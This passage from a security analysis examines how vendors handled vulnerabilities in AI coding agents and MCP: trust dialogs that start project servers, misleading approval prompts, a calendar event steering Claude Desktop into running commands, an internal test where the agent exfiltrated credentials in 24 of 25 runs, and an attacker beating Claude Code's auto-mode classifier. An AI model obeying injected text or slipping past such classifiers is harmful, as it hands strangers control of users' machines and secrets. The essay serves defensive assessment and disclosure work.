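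The September attack worked only if the project arrived with its version-control data intact, as it would in a shared archive. An ordinary copy from GitHub leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI still published three CVEs for the same class of fault in Codex, and stressed in one of the records that the code ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

Cursor, the maker of a rival coding agent, reached a different verdict on a similar flaw. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Manifold told Cursor on 20 July about a command that ran before the trust prompt, and that Cursor moved the command behind the prompt three days later. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", meaning it had no security impact, and published no advisory. Its reasons were that the victim had to open an attacker's project and that the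 report had not demonstrated a bypass of workspace trust.

Neither reason is persuasive. Manifold replied to the first that developers use the product to open other people's projects, and that a 2025 flaw with the same precondition had received a CVE number and a score of 8.8. The second is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the command wait for the user's trust and so suggests that it had previously bypassed the trust prompt. The decision also meant that no advisory reached people who were still running the old version.

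### Two rulings on what a yes allows

Cases are harder when the user has already agreed. In July 2025, before they found the flaw in the startup dialog, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that Claude Code ran a project's commands as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. The prompt mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they had expected a second prompt before anything ran, but none appeared.

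Anthropic accepted the report and published it as GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6. The only flaw described in the advisory, as reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), is the wording of the warning, which "did not properly document" that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) lists a severity of 8.7, and OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* lists the same figure for CVE-2025-59536, in which code ran without waiting for any answer. Anthropic's fix was a clearer dialog warning that a project could run commands through its list of MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools.

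Adversa AI reported in May 2026 that version 2.1 of Claude Code had replaced that warning with a "Quick safety check" that asks whether the user created the project or trusts it. The new dialog mentions that Claude Code can read, edit and execute files "here", but it doesn't mention MCP servers. Adversa AI built a test project that defined an MCP server and contained the setting that approved it. When a user pressed Enter to accept the folder, the server started with all the powers of the user's account, before the model had done anything.

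Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It holds that selecting "Yes, I trust this folder" means consenting to the project's full configuration, including its servers and the settings that approve them. On this view, the trust boundary is working as designed when code runs after consent, and CVE-2025-59536 violated it because the code ran before.

Adversa AI does not dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there, but it objects that the consent is uninformed. It argues that a reasonable user would take the question to be about the code in the folder, and would not expect a yes to start a program that can read login keys, cloud credentials and other projects elsewhere on the machine. The older dialog warned of this and let people trust a folder while leaving its servers off.

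Adversa AI also points out that when a project tries to switch off permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning that defaults to refusal. It considers the servers more dangerous because they start on their own, while switching off the checks has no effect until the model uses a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning adds protection to one but isn't evidence that the other lacks a boundary. Adversa AI leaves Anthropic to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, but says users are clearly not making an informed decision.

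The rule that Anthropic gave Adversa AI cannot explain both rulings. In 2025 the user had also said yes before anything ran, so under that rule the boundary had worked and there was nothing to publish, but Anthropic published a high-severity advisory.

A narrower rule might reconcile them, namely that a vendor is responsible for a prompt that misleads users but not for one that is merely brief. The 2025 warning led users to expect a second question, while the 2026 dialog doesn't suggest one and does disclose that files may run. But the advisory doesn't fit this rule well, because it describes the defect as the old warning's failure to document that files could run without further confirmation. The new wording, as Adversa AI quotes it, omits this too. The word "here" may even mislead users, since a server can reach files far outside the folder.

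The 2025 fix, which made the dialog clearer, is also evidence. By Christey and Harris's reasoning about unwritten policies, it shows that Anthropic wanted people to know that a project could start programs. Version 2.1 removed that information but still let projects start programs. Adversa AI didn't make this argument, and its table of Anthropic's earlier patches, which begins in October 2025, leaves out GHSA-ph6w, the precedent most favourable to its case.

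The two rulings are therefore inconsistent unless Anthropic adopts the narrower rule, and the earlier ruling is easier to defend. If accepting the prompt transfers responsibility from the vendor to the user, the vendor has to describe what the user is taking on. An assessor who finds the TrustFall behaviour can fairly record that the vendor declined to treat it as a vulnerability but had previously treated a very similar omission as one.

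### What four agents tell their users

Adversa AI ran the same test on three other command-line agents. All four agents preselected the answer that accepted the folder, and they started the project's servers once the user chose it.

| Agent | Mentions that the project can start MCP servers | Names each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
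| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI gives its users the most information, so its maker has the strongest case that they agreed to the servers. However, the project's author chooses the servers' names and can make a hostile one sound routine, which weakens that case. Users would learn more from seeing the command each server runs, but only if they took the time to read it and could understand it.

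Adversa AI concluded that the problem was a shared convention rather than one vendor's bug, and that a convention can't be reported to a vendor. It recommends that agents ask about each server separately, with refusal as the default, and ignore approvals that come from inside the project. Ignoring those approvals would help even people who never read prompts. Anthropic's November documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's servers but also mentions sessions that skip it, so an assessor should test whether the installed version still lets a project approve its own servers.

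### The argument from consent

A vendor that relies on the user's yes is making an argument with four premises:

1. The agent asked the user before the effect occurred.
2. The user understood what a yes would allow.
3. The user could refuse.
4. The user agreed to this effect, and not just to something related.
5. Therefore the user authorised the effect, and nobody crossed a boundary.

Habitual clicking mainly undermines the second premise. People approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, which is consistent with how few of its paid testers refused a dangerous command. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users,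 though they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting is a sensible way to supervise a model that has gone off course, but it doesn't help against a server that does its damage at startup.

A prompt doesn't protect against an attacker if the user doesn't read it. A vendor can fairly argue that the user is still responsible, since people are bound by contracts they sign without reading and no software can force users to pay attention. That argument is weaker when the vendor has measured this inattention and preselects "yes".

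Even attentive people can authorise something they don't understand. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by sending an employee an email that asked for help with a task and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The employee had started the agent and supplied the instruction, so no approval rule based on the user's wishes would have flagged it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have stopped the theft.

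The third premise is true on a developer's own machine, but refusing now means giving up more. The older Claude Code dialog let someone accept a project and leave its servers off. Now they must accept everything or do without the agent in that folder. People who want the agent's help examining a stranger's project have the best reason to refuse, but if they do, they lose that help.

Anthropic already enforces part of the fourth premise. It treated the forged trust location as a vulnerability because a user who accepts one folder has not accepted another. Claude Code saves a user's acceptance for each directory, so an assessor should also check whether acceptance given in January covers a server added to the project in June.

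The argument fails in a build pipeline because no prompt appears. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 documentation that non-interactive runs disable trust verification. Adversa AI tested this with Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub. A server defined in the project's files started without anyone clicking anything and sent the researchers' planted secret to an address they controlled.

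Anthropic's refusal is weakest for runs that have no dialog, because its rule is about what users accept in one. The maintainers did decide in advance to run an agent on other people's changes, and Anthropic had documented the missing prompt. But neither fact shows that anyone agreed to run a particular stranger's program, and the CVE Program's current rules excuse a default only if it is widely known. Google treated automatic folder trust in Gemini CLI's pipelines as a vulnerability.

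### When the agent should have asked

Approval prompts for single commands can fail in three ways: no prompt appears, the prompt misdescribes the action, or the user approves something harmful. Anthropic has issued CVEs for cases where no prompt appeared.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) attributes one case to an error in how Claude Code parsed commands, which let an untrusted command run without confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the other to an overly broad list of safe commands, which let an attacker have the agent read a file and send its contents elsewhere, also without confirmation. To exploit either flaw reliably, an attacker first had to get text into the model's context, so both attacks were prompt injections. But each also relied on a specific mistake that Anthropic could correct, which puts both flaws under the exception the CVE Program makes for imperfect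 protective measures.

OpenClaw describes its approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", not as isolation between hostile users. Each approval is tied to the exact request and, as far as the software can manage, to the local files that the request names directly. Approvals do not account for everything a program may load once it is running. OpenClaw tells operators who need a strong boundary to use a sandbox or separate machines.

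The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic also warns that an approved command can write wherever the user can, so neither relies on approval to confine a command. They differ in what they owe a user when the prompt never appears. Claude Code asked for approval by default in 2025, and many of its users had no other protection. OpenClaw doesn't ask by default, but an operator who turned approvals on, perhaps because the agent reads email from strangers, relied on the prompt as much as any Claude Code user. OpenClaw's remark about hostile users sharing an agent doesn't clearly cover an outsider's command that bypasses that operator's prompt.

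Text-based command filters have generally proved weak, and the August 2026 version of Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes their failures in open-source coding agents as structural. A vendor that calls such a filter a security boundary should expect to keep receiving valid vulnerability reports.

Prompts that describe an action wrongly are the most disputed. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reported one in November. It came from Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor, which has more than 30 million installations. When the agent tried to write through a link that led out of the project, the extension asked for approval but displayed a path that appeared to be inside the project, so even someone who read the prompt carefully would not have known they were approving a write outside it.

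Anthropic closed the report as informative. According to the researcher, the company replied that the prompt was a sufficient control, that the details shown in it were not part of that control, and that such links were outside its permission threat model. The researcher answered that the public rules of Anthropic's reporting programme did not exclude such links, and that if opening a folder meant trusting every link in it, Claude Code would have no reason to ask about them.

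The researcher has the stronger argument. If a prompt names one file and the agent writes to another, the user has not approved that write. Anthropic's position is also hard to reconcile with GHSA-ph6w, where the only defect was the text of a prompt. And the company seems to recognise the problem elsewhere. Its engineers write that Claude Cowork must find where a link leads before checking a path, because a link in an approved folder can otherwise lead outside it. Adversa AI had reported a related fault in the command-line version of Claude Code in May. Anthropic rejected that report as out of scope too, but some weeks later it changed the prompt to show the true destination. The researcher found that version 2.1.322 of the extension still lacked the change.

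A harmful action that was genuinely approved is rarely treated as a product flaw, and a growing share of approval decisions no longer involve a person. Since mid-August 2026, Claude Code has started by default in auto mode, where a classifier decides what to approve. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, who had earlier tested Antigravity, ran three variants of an attack five times each and got an attacker's code past the classifier in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. By contrast, 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs failed. Both findings can be accurate, because Rehberger built his attack around the agent's likely reactions and calls his results representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive.

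Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. Most new sessions start in auto mode, which in his paraphrase rests on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". In 2025, a command that ran without an approval prompt was evidence of a bug, but in auto mode it may only show that the classifier made a poor judgment, which Anthropic does not count as a vulnerability. The user's explicit ask and deny rules still apply in auto mode, so a report of a command that ignored one would be stronger.

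### The flaw in Antigravity's Secure Mode

Google's handling of Antigravity shows how much a product's promised protections can affect whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. In November 2025, Google listed injected commands as a known issue that earned no reward. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* describes a flaw that also began with injected text but bypassed Secure Mode, the product's strictest setting. Secure Mode ran commands in a sandbox, restricted network access and kept the agent from writing outside the working folder. One built-in search tool ran before those protections could check it, and an attacker could use it to run code.

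Pillar Security reported this to Google on 6 January 2026. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. Pillar researcher Dan Lisichkin said the attack worked in "the exact configuration a security-conscious user would rely on". This case differs from earlier ones because the user had switched on a setting that Google offered as protection against a fooled model, not because the model was easier to fool.

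Other vendors have left similar gaps in what their sandboxes cover. Cursor's early command ran outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on, and Manifold found that it still did after Cursor fixed the timing. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) describes CVE-2026-88968, a macOS flaw that let sandboxed code redirect one of those edits outside the workspace. A user who hears that an agent "runs in a sandbox" may reasonably assume that all of its tools do, so a vendor that sandboxes only the shell should say so next to the setting that turns the sandbox on.

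## Who is responsible when the danger comes from a protocol or a combination of tools?

Anthropic wrote both Claude Code and the trust prompt that guards it, so it is clearly the responsible party when the prompt fails. Responsibility is harder to assign when a dangerous ability comes from a standard that many companies build on, or appears only after someone installs two tools from different makers. Early in 2026, researchers brought Anthropic a case of each kind, and it declined to treat either as a vulnerability.

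### How MCP starts a program

An application can connect over a network to an MCP server that is already running, or start one on its own machine. For local servers, MCP has a transport called STDIO, named after standard input and output, the channels through which programs on one computer pass text to each other. Cantina, a company that audits software for security, traced the process through the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that handle MCP for developers:

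1. A configuration entry names a program and the arguments to give it. It may also set a working folder and environment settings.
2. The application passes this entry to the SDK.
3. The SDK asks the operating system to start the program, which normally gets the application's own privileges.
4. The SDK and the program exchange messages, and the agent learns which tools the program offers.

If the program isn't an MCP server, the exchange fails and the application receives an error, but the program has already run. That order is hard to avoid because an SDK has to start a program to check whether it supports MCP.

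A developer can safely use the entry to start, for instance, a Python script that comes with the application. But anyone else who can write the entry can start any program that the application's account may run. Some web applications put the entry on a settings page that visitors or ordinary customers can edit. Others leave it off the page, but their servers still accept it in a request. Coding agents usually keep their entries in a file, so a stranger whose text steers the model may be able to get the agent to add one.

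OX Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws, calls this command injection. The usual remedy is to keep the program and its arguments separate, which the TypeScript SDK, at least, already does. That doesn't help here, because an attacker who can name the program doesn't need to insert a command into an argument. Both sides call the developer's task "sanitising", which is misleading because a field meant to hold a command can't be cleaned. The developer has to control who fills it in.

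### What OX found

OX published its findings on 15 April 2026 in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, after five months of research and more than 30 private reports to vendors. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the research began when OX's researchers noticed that GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, would run any command a user entered as an MCP server. They first blamed a library by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to the MCP code underneath.

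The best evidence in the report is that OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. One was Letta, a service for building agents. Its settings page offered only servers reached over a network, but Letta's production machines also accepted a STDIO entry. A customer could therefore run programs on Letta's computers, even if the protocol was working as intended.

OX's larger numbers are weaker evidence. It counts more than 150 million downloads of MCP software, but automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and an application that starts only its own fixed servers isn't exposed however many people install it. OX also estimates "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* (2026), the researchers found 7,000 servers on public addresses with STDIO active and extrapolated the rest. VentureBeat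 mentions a ratio without stating it, but the totals imply about 28 unseen instances for each one OX could see. Instances that OX couldn't see from the internet are also harder for an outsider to reach, so the "complete takeover" in OX's subtitle fits them poorly. Even a visible server is at risk only if outsiders can set the command. VentureBeat's article ends by crediting OX with having "documented" 200,000 servers, although that number is an upper estimate.

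OX's summary table of CVE numbers has ten entries but lists CVE-2026-33224 twice, once for Bisheng and once for Jaaz. OX's fuller *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Jaaz under CVE-2026-30616, which gives the ten entries ten different numbers. It also includes numbers for two more products, Flowise and LangBot. Anyone who copied the summary table into an assessment would send Jaaz users to another product's record.

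OX has a commercial interest in a large, frightening total, since the same page advertises that its product can detect the pattern. That is a reason to discount its estimate, but not what it reports about the six platforms.

### Where the CVE numbers went

| Software | Who could set the command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Anyone who could open its web interface | CVE-2025-65720 |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered, and registration was open | CVE-2026-33224, patched |
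| DocsGPT | A user of the service, through an option its page did not show | CVE-2026-26015, patched |
| Windsurf | The author of a web page that the agent read | CVE-2026-30615 |
| Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot | The same, but only if the user approved at least one step | Vendors declined OX's reports |
| MCP's SDKs, LangChain's adapters, FastMCP | Whomever the application's developer lets in | Maintainers declined |

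Products received CVE numbers where an outsider could reach the command field, but the shared code underneath them received none. This difference follows from the facts an assessor needs about any finding. Bisheng's new customer caused the command to run, had no earlier right to run programs on the server, and crossed the boundary any web service implies between its customers and its machines. The SDK receives an entry from the application and cannot determine who wrote it.

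The pattern has exceptions. OX's advisory lists no number for Letta, which fixed its own website, or for LangFlow, an AI workflow builder that would give any visitor a session token. A missing number is therefore poor evidence that a product was safe.

Windsurf differs from the other coding agents only in how it handled approval. Its agent could change the configuration file without the user seeing the change, and the new server then started at once. The makers of the other agents told OX that a user who allows the edit has authorised the result. OX objects that people may allow it without knowing what the file will do. Cursor had already accepted part of that objection. Cantina describes an earlier advisory in which Cursor treated an injection that added an MCP server as a vulnerability and stopped its agent from writing such files without approval. But requiring approval only partly fixes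 the problem if the request doesn't tell the user that a program is about to start.

### Why the maintainers declined

OX asked Anthropic to change MCP itself, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected". OX reports that Anthropic also called the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for sanitising input, though VentureBeat notes that this wording is OX's. ITPro quotes a fuller reply to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the finding because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for a coding agent whose user sees a permission prompt, but it doesn't fit Letta or Bisheng, where the attacker was the user and the company that owned the server saw no prompt.

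Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO nine days after OX first wrote to the company in January. According to ITPro, the policy holds developers responsible for securing their code. OX's researchers replied that the change "didn't fix anything".

Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The MCP project's *Security Policy* explains the trust model more carefully than Anthropic's short replies. A local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the application that started it has full control over it, so the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. The policy also states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. It still covers some reports about STDIO, including those where an attacker can reach the same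 code over a network or escape a sandbox.

Chen's hatchway test supports this policy when a malicious server attacks the application beside it, because that server is already running code on the machine and gains little. But OX's cases involve a visitor who should never have been able to start a server. Whoever let that visitor reach the command field made the mistake, and in most of OX's cases that was the developer of the web application.

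Other maintainers gave the same answer. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes LangChain, which says application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP, which notes that the specification requires starting a process. flyingpenguin sees this agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about threats. The maintainers may agree simply because a library that passes a command along has no more information about its origin than the SDK does.

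A comparison with ordinary programming languages also supports the maintainers. Python has a function that starts whatever program the caller names. When a website passes a visitor's text to it, the website gets the CVE number, not Python. But a programmer who calls that function knows that it starts programs, whereas one who adds "MCP server settings" to a web page may think they are adding a connection. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes from March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Developers would have benefited from seeing that sentence next to the command field.

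Many of them evidently misunderstood. OX's advisory lists five further CVEs, in products such as LibreChat and MCP Inspector, that other researchers found separately. OX attributes them to the same cause. Carter Rees, an AI executive interviewed by VentureBeat, argues that a flaw repeated across so many independent products "stops being a developer mistake". Rees is right that the repetition made the next case predictable. But repetition doesn't establish that the protocol itself has a vulnerability, just as the spread of SQL injection didn't establish that SQL had one.

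### Would an allowlist have prevented it?

One of the SDK changes OX proposes is an allowlist of commands, but its own research is the best argument against it. Flowise and Upsonic, two other tools for building agents, already allowed only a few programs, and OX got past both lists because some of those programs can start others. The programs that can do this are common ways of launching MCP servers, so a list that works for all SDK users would have to include them. OX concludes that filters in individual products are inadequate, but the same filter would be no stronger inside the SDK.

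It would be better for the developer or administrator to list each allowed command in full, with all its arguments, and let users choose from the list by name. OX suggested this to Anthropic, and Cantina recommends it to companies. It would have stopped the attacks on public web platforms, whose customers didn't need to write their own commands. On a developer's laptop, people want to add servers that nobody listed in advance, so someone would still have to decide what to allow and write the new entry. OX also proposed a manifest, a file declaring what the SDK may start, which has the same limit. An attacker who steers the agent can also change the manifest if the agent is able to edit it.

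OX's most modest proposal is to make developers switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. React, a library for building web pages, similarly puts "dangerously" in the name of its property for inserting raw HTML. Such names don't block anything, but they alert programmers and code reviewers. In OX's example, however, the setting appears on a fixed and harmless entry. If every local server needed it, developers would soon copy it without thinking. The SDK could instead require the setting only for commands that a program assembles while running, though developers would have to identify those commands.

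VentureBeat presents the argument for not changing the transport, which is that a transport built to start local programs has to start them, and any restriction moves the danger into the programs it still starts. This is a persuasive argument against the allowlist, but not against a clearer name or a more prominent warning, which would take the project very little effort.

The project's one firm requirement for applications is that those offering one-click setup of local servers must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and obtain explicit approval, according to Cantina's summary of the project's *Security Best Practices* (2025). The folder-trust dialog that Adversa AI tested in Claude Code started a project's servers without mentioning them. The rule concerns installation, so Anthropic could argue that it doesn't cover a trust dialog, but the danger it addresses is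 the same.

MCP still leaves much of the enforcement to the people who use it. According to the internet company Akamai, a large revision in July 2026 removed several old weaknesses, including a form of session hijacking. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision also shifts security duties from the protocol to developers and their servers. Developers have struggled with the duties they already had. In November, Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the company Alt Security had found dozens more vulnerabilities in software built on MCP, many still without a fix.

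### The calendar and the command runner

LayerX, a browser-security company, described the other case on 9 February 2026 in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Extensions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, are MCP servers that people install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They run outside any sandbox, with the user's full access to the machine.

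LayerX's test user had connected Google Calendar to Claude and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download code and build it. Claude read the event, passed the instructions to Desktop Commander, and the code ran. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score and said more than 10,000 users were exposed.

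Neither tool had malfunctioned. A calendar connector that only reads events can't run anything, even if an event is hostile. A command runner is reasonable for someone who wants Claude to do technical work, as long as only the owner's requests reach it. Together, the two tools gave anyone who could add an event to the calendar a possible route to the shell. Willison's lethal trifecta is a warning about combinations like this, though here the attacker could do harm without stealing data.

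LayerX thinks calendar text should never reach a command runner without explicit consent. That goes a little far, since someone might want Claude to act on a reminder they wrote to run a weekly backup script. But Claude had no reliable way to distinguish the owner's event from a stranger's.

Anthropic told LayerX that the finding "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that Claude Desktop's MCP support is a tool for local development, that users choose which servers to run, and that those servers have whatever access the user has. A spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts".

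That last condition is important, and LayerX leaves it out. LayerX stresses that no confirmation prompt appeared, but according to Anthropic, that was because the user had switched it off. If so, the case resembles that of the maintainer who switched off the agent's approval prompts.

### Did the user accept the combination?

Anthropic's reply establishes that the user accepted Desktop Commander and the calendar, but not that they accepted a route from one to the other. People install tools one at a time, and the number of routes grows much faster than the number of tools. With *n* tools, text can take *n*(*n* − 1) routes from one tool to another, so two tools have 2 routes and ten have 90. A user who carefully considered each of ten tools would still not have considered any of the routes between them unless something prompted them to.

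Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software, but this comparison overlooks how the tools are connected. Installing an ordinary calendar program and an ordinary terminal doesn't let appointments run commands, because nothing connects the two. In Claude Desktop, the model connects them, and Anthropic supplies both the model and the application that gives it the tools.

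The standing permission is better evidence for Anthropic. A person who lets a command runner work without prompts has accepted that Claude will sometimes run commands they haven't seen. Whether they also accepted that a stranger might choose those commands depends on the wording of the permission screen and documentation. If either included a prominent warning that text from other connected tools could trigger commands, the finding is an unsafe deployment. If the screen covered only whether to trust Desktop Commander, the user agreed to much less than Anthropic claims. An assessor should record the screen's exact wording and the default permission, and repeat the test with prompts on. If a command still ran without a prompt, that would be a vulnerability by Anthropic's own reasoning.

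The makers of individual tools also exclude what they can't control. HashiCorp makes Vault, a program that stores companies' passwords and keys. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes concerns about the underlying AI model from the threat model, and warns that a malicious server may override a trusted server's tools when both are connected. The exclusion is reasonable because HashiCorp doesn't know which model or other tools a customer will use. But when the tool's maker excludes the model and the application's maker excludes the tools, neither threat model covers the combination. That leaves the user to assess it, probably without a written threat model.

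The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that some developers build overly permissive tools because they assume the model will use them sensibly. But an attacker may manipulate the model, or the customer may replace it with a weaker one.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

The Frontier Model Forum and Roy Paz of LayerX both speak of "shared responsibility", and Paz wants it made clear who secures each layer. Legal scholars often begin with what Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a loss at the lowest cost. Foresight also matters, because nobody can prevent a danger at low cost if they have no means of noticing it.

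| Party | What it can foresee | What it can change cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol author | That some developers will expose the command field, though not which ones | Names, warnings and examples in the SDKs |
| Product maker | Who can reach its settings, which tools are connected, and what the model has just read | Defaults, access to the command field, and a further prompt before a risky action |
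| Tool author | How much damage its own tool can do | The tool's powers, and a confirmation of its own |
| Deployer | Which networks and credentials the product can reach | Exposure to the internet, and isolation |
| User | What they want done | Which tools to install, and whether to grant a standing permission |

For the attacks on web platforms, the product maker is clearly more responsible than the protocol's designers. Letta knew that its customers shouldn't run programs on its servers, and it could refuse STDIO entries without affecting anyone else's software. The protocol's designers would have had to restrict everyone to protect the customers of a few careless platforms. They still owed developers a plain warning, especially after the same mistake recurred.

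LangFlow shows how deployers and product makers can share responsibility for a failure. OX found 915 copies on the public internet. LangFlow's makers had designed it for local use, and the people who exposed those copies could have used a firewall. But LangFlow also logged visitors in automatically by default. In October 2026 IBM, which owns LangFlow, published two critical CVEs for a related attack by a different route (Trent, 2026, *MCP as the New Attack Surface*). An earlier fix had shortened visitors' automatic sessions, but LangFlow still issued them. Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default in the official packages, which protected customers who upgraded, even if they had never heard of the problem. Authorised users can still build workflows that run code, so IBM kept the dangerous feature and restricted who could reach it.

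In the calendar case, the party that can most easily prevent the harm is again the product maker, Anthropic. Google Calendar's connector can't detect that a command runner is installed, and Desktop Commander can't detect that a request began in an invitation, but Claude Desktop has access to both facts. It could ask the user again whenever the model tries to run a command after reading text that outsiders can write, even if the user has granted a standing permission. It could also run extensions in a sandbox by default. This would break extensions whose purpose is to reach the whole machine, but it is probably the better option, because extra prompts would annoy people and people approve most prompts anyway.

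The user could have prevented the attack even more easily, by leaving the approval prompt on. This is the best reply to LayerX, and it would settle the question if users understood what they were giving up. But Anthropic's own figures on how rarely people refuse a dangerous command suggest that vendors can't rely on such decisions, however little effort each one takes.

Anthropic's responsibility is harder to judge because it has several roles. As the creator of MCP, it can fairly argue that a general standard shouldn't decide which programs people run. That defense doesn't apply to Claude Desktop, where Anthropic chooses the defaults, operates the marketplace and decides when the model must ask the user. Even so, a party's ability to prevent a loss doesn't prove that its product has a vulnerability. Anthropic may have been entitled to decline LayerX's report under the CVE Program's definitions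 and still have been the company that should act on it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law will soon assign some of these duties regardless of what a vendor's threat model excludes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Its main duties fall on manufacturers that place such products on the European market. A written specification such as MCP is not a product, but an SDK may be. The Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially and gives lighter duties to "stewards", organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation could be a steward for MCP.

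The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't refer to a security policy, as the CVE Program's does, and makes no exception for intended behaviour. A model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text is plausibly a "susceptibility", so calling the behaviour "by design" is a weaker defence under the Act than before a CVE Numbering Authority.

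Manufacturers don't have to remove everything that meets this broad definition. The Act's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* require them to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where that requirement applies in light of their risk assessment. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. Microchip's *Security by Design*, a chipmaker's guide, takes this to exclude attacks that work only in a laboratory or a test mode. OX's commands ran on live platforms, so that exclusion would not have helped the platforms' owners. Regulators have yet to settle whether an injection that succeeds once in several hundred attempts counts as exploitable.

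The same requirements include a "secure by default configuration". A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, but the maker of a mass-market agent can't rely on that exception. LangFlow's automatic login would have been hard to defend under this rule. An agent that runs commands without asking is a less clear case, because its maker could argue that a sandbox or other limits make the default reasonably safe.

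The Act's *General Provisions* define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a product's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour "or interaction with other systems". That definition seems to fit combinations of tools, but it may not be needed in the calendar case. LayerX's user used both tools as their makers intended, so the combination is a foreseeable *use*, which the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover anyway. Misuse matters more for the instructions, which must tell users about foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create significant security risks. Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over components they obtain from others, including open-source ones, so a company that builds MCP's SDK into a product can't answer a regulator simply by blaming the SDK.

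As of December 2026, most of this is not yet in force. The requirements for design, defaults and instructions apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had a duty to report since 11 September 2026, including for products they were selling before then. According to *Glossary*, a guide to the Act's terms, a manufacturer that discovers an actively exploited vulnerability must notify the responsible national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must then send further notices at 72 hours and once there is a fix. A similar procedure applies to severe security incidents.

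The duty to report a vulnerability applies only when a malicious actor is using it, so neither OX's tests nor LayerX's demonstration would have triggered that duty. If a criminal used a calendar invitation to run code on a European customer's computer, Anthropic would have one day after learning of the attack to decide whether the law required a report, and its statement that such attacks fall outside its threat model would not settle the question.

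## How severe is an attack that may or may not persuade the model?

Many companies use a severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and is maintained by FIRST, a non-profit organisation for incident-response teams. Merchants that process credit cards also have to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, according to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019).

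Vulnerabilities in agents are hard to score consistently. The Gemini CLI flaw that let a stranger's settings run code in a build pipeline has scores of 10.0 and 7.8 in public records, under different versions of CVSS. The attack in which a bug report makes a maintainer's agent send out a credential can be scored as either 10.0 or 7.8 under a single version.

### Scoring the stranger's bug report

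A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage follows. FIRST defines the metrics in its version 3.1 specification, which many advisories still use. Five of them matter most here.

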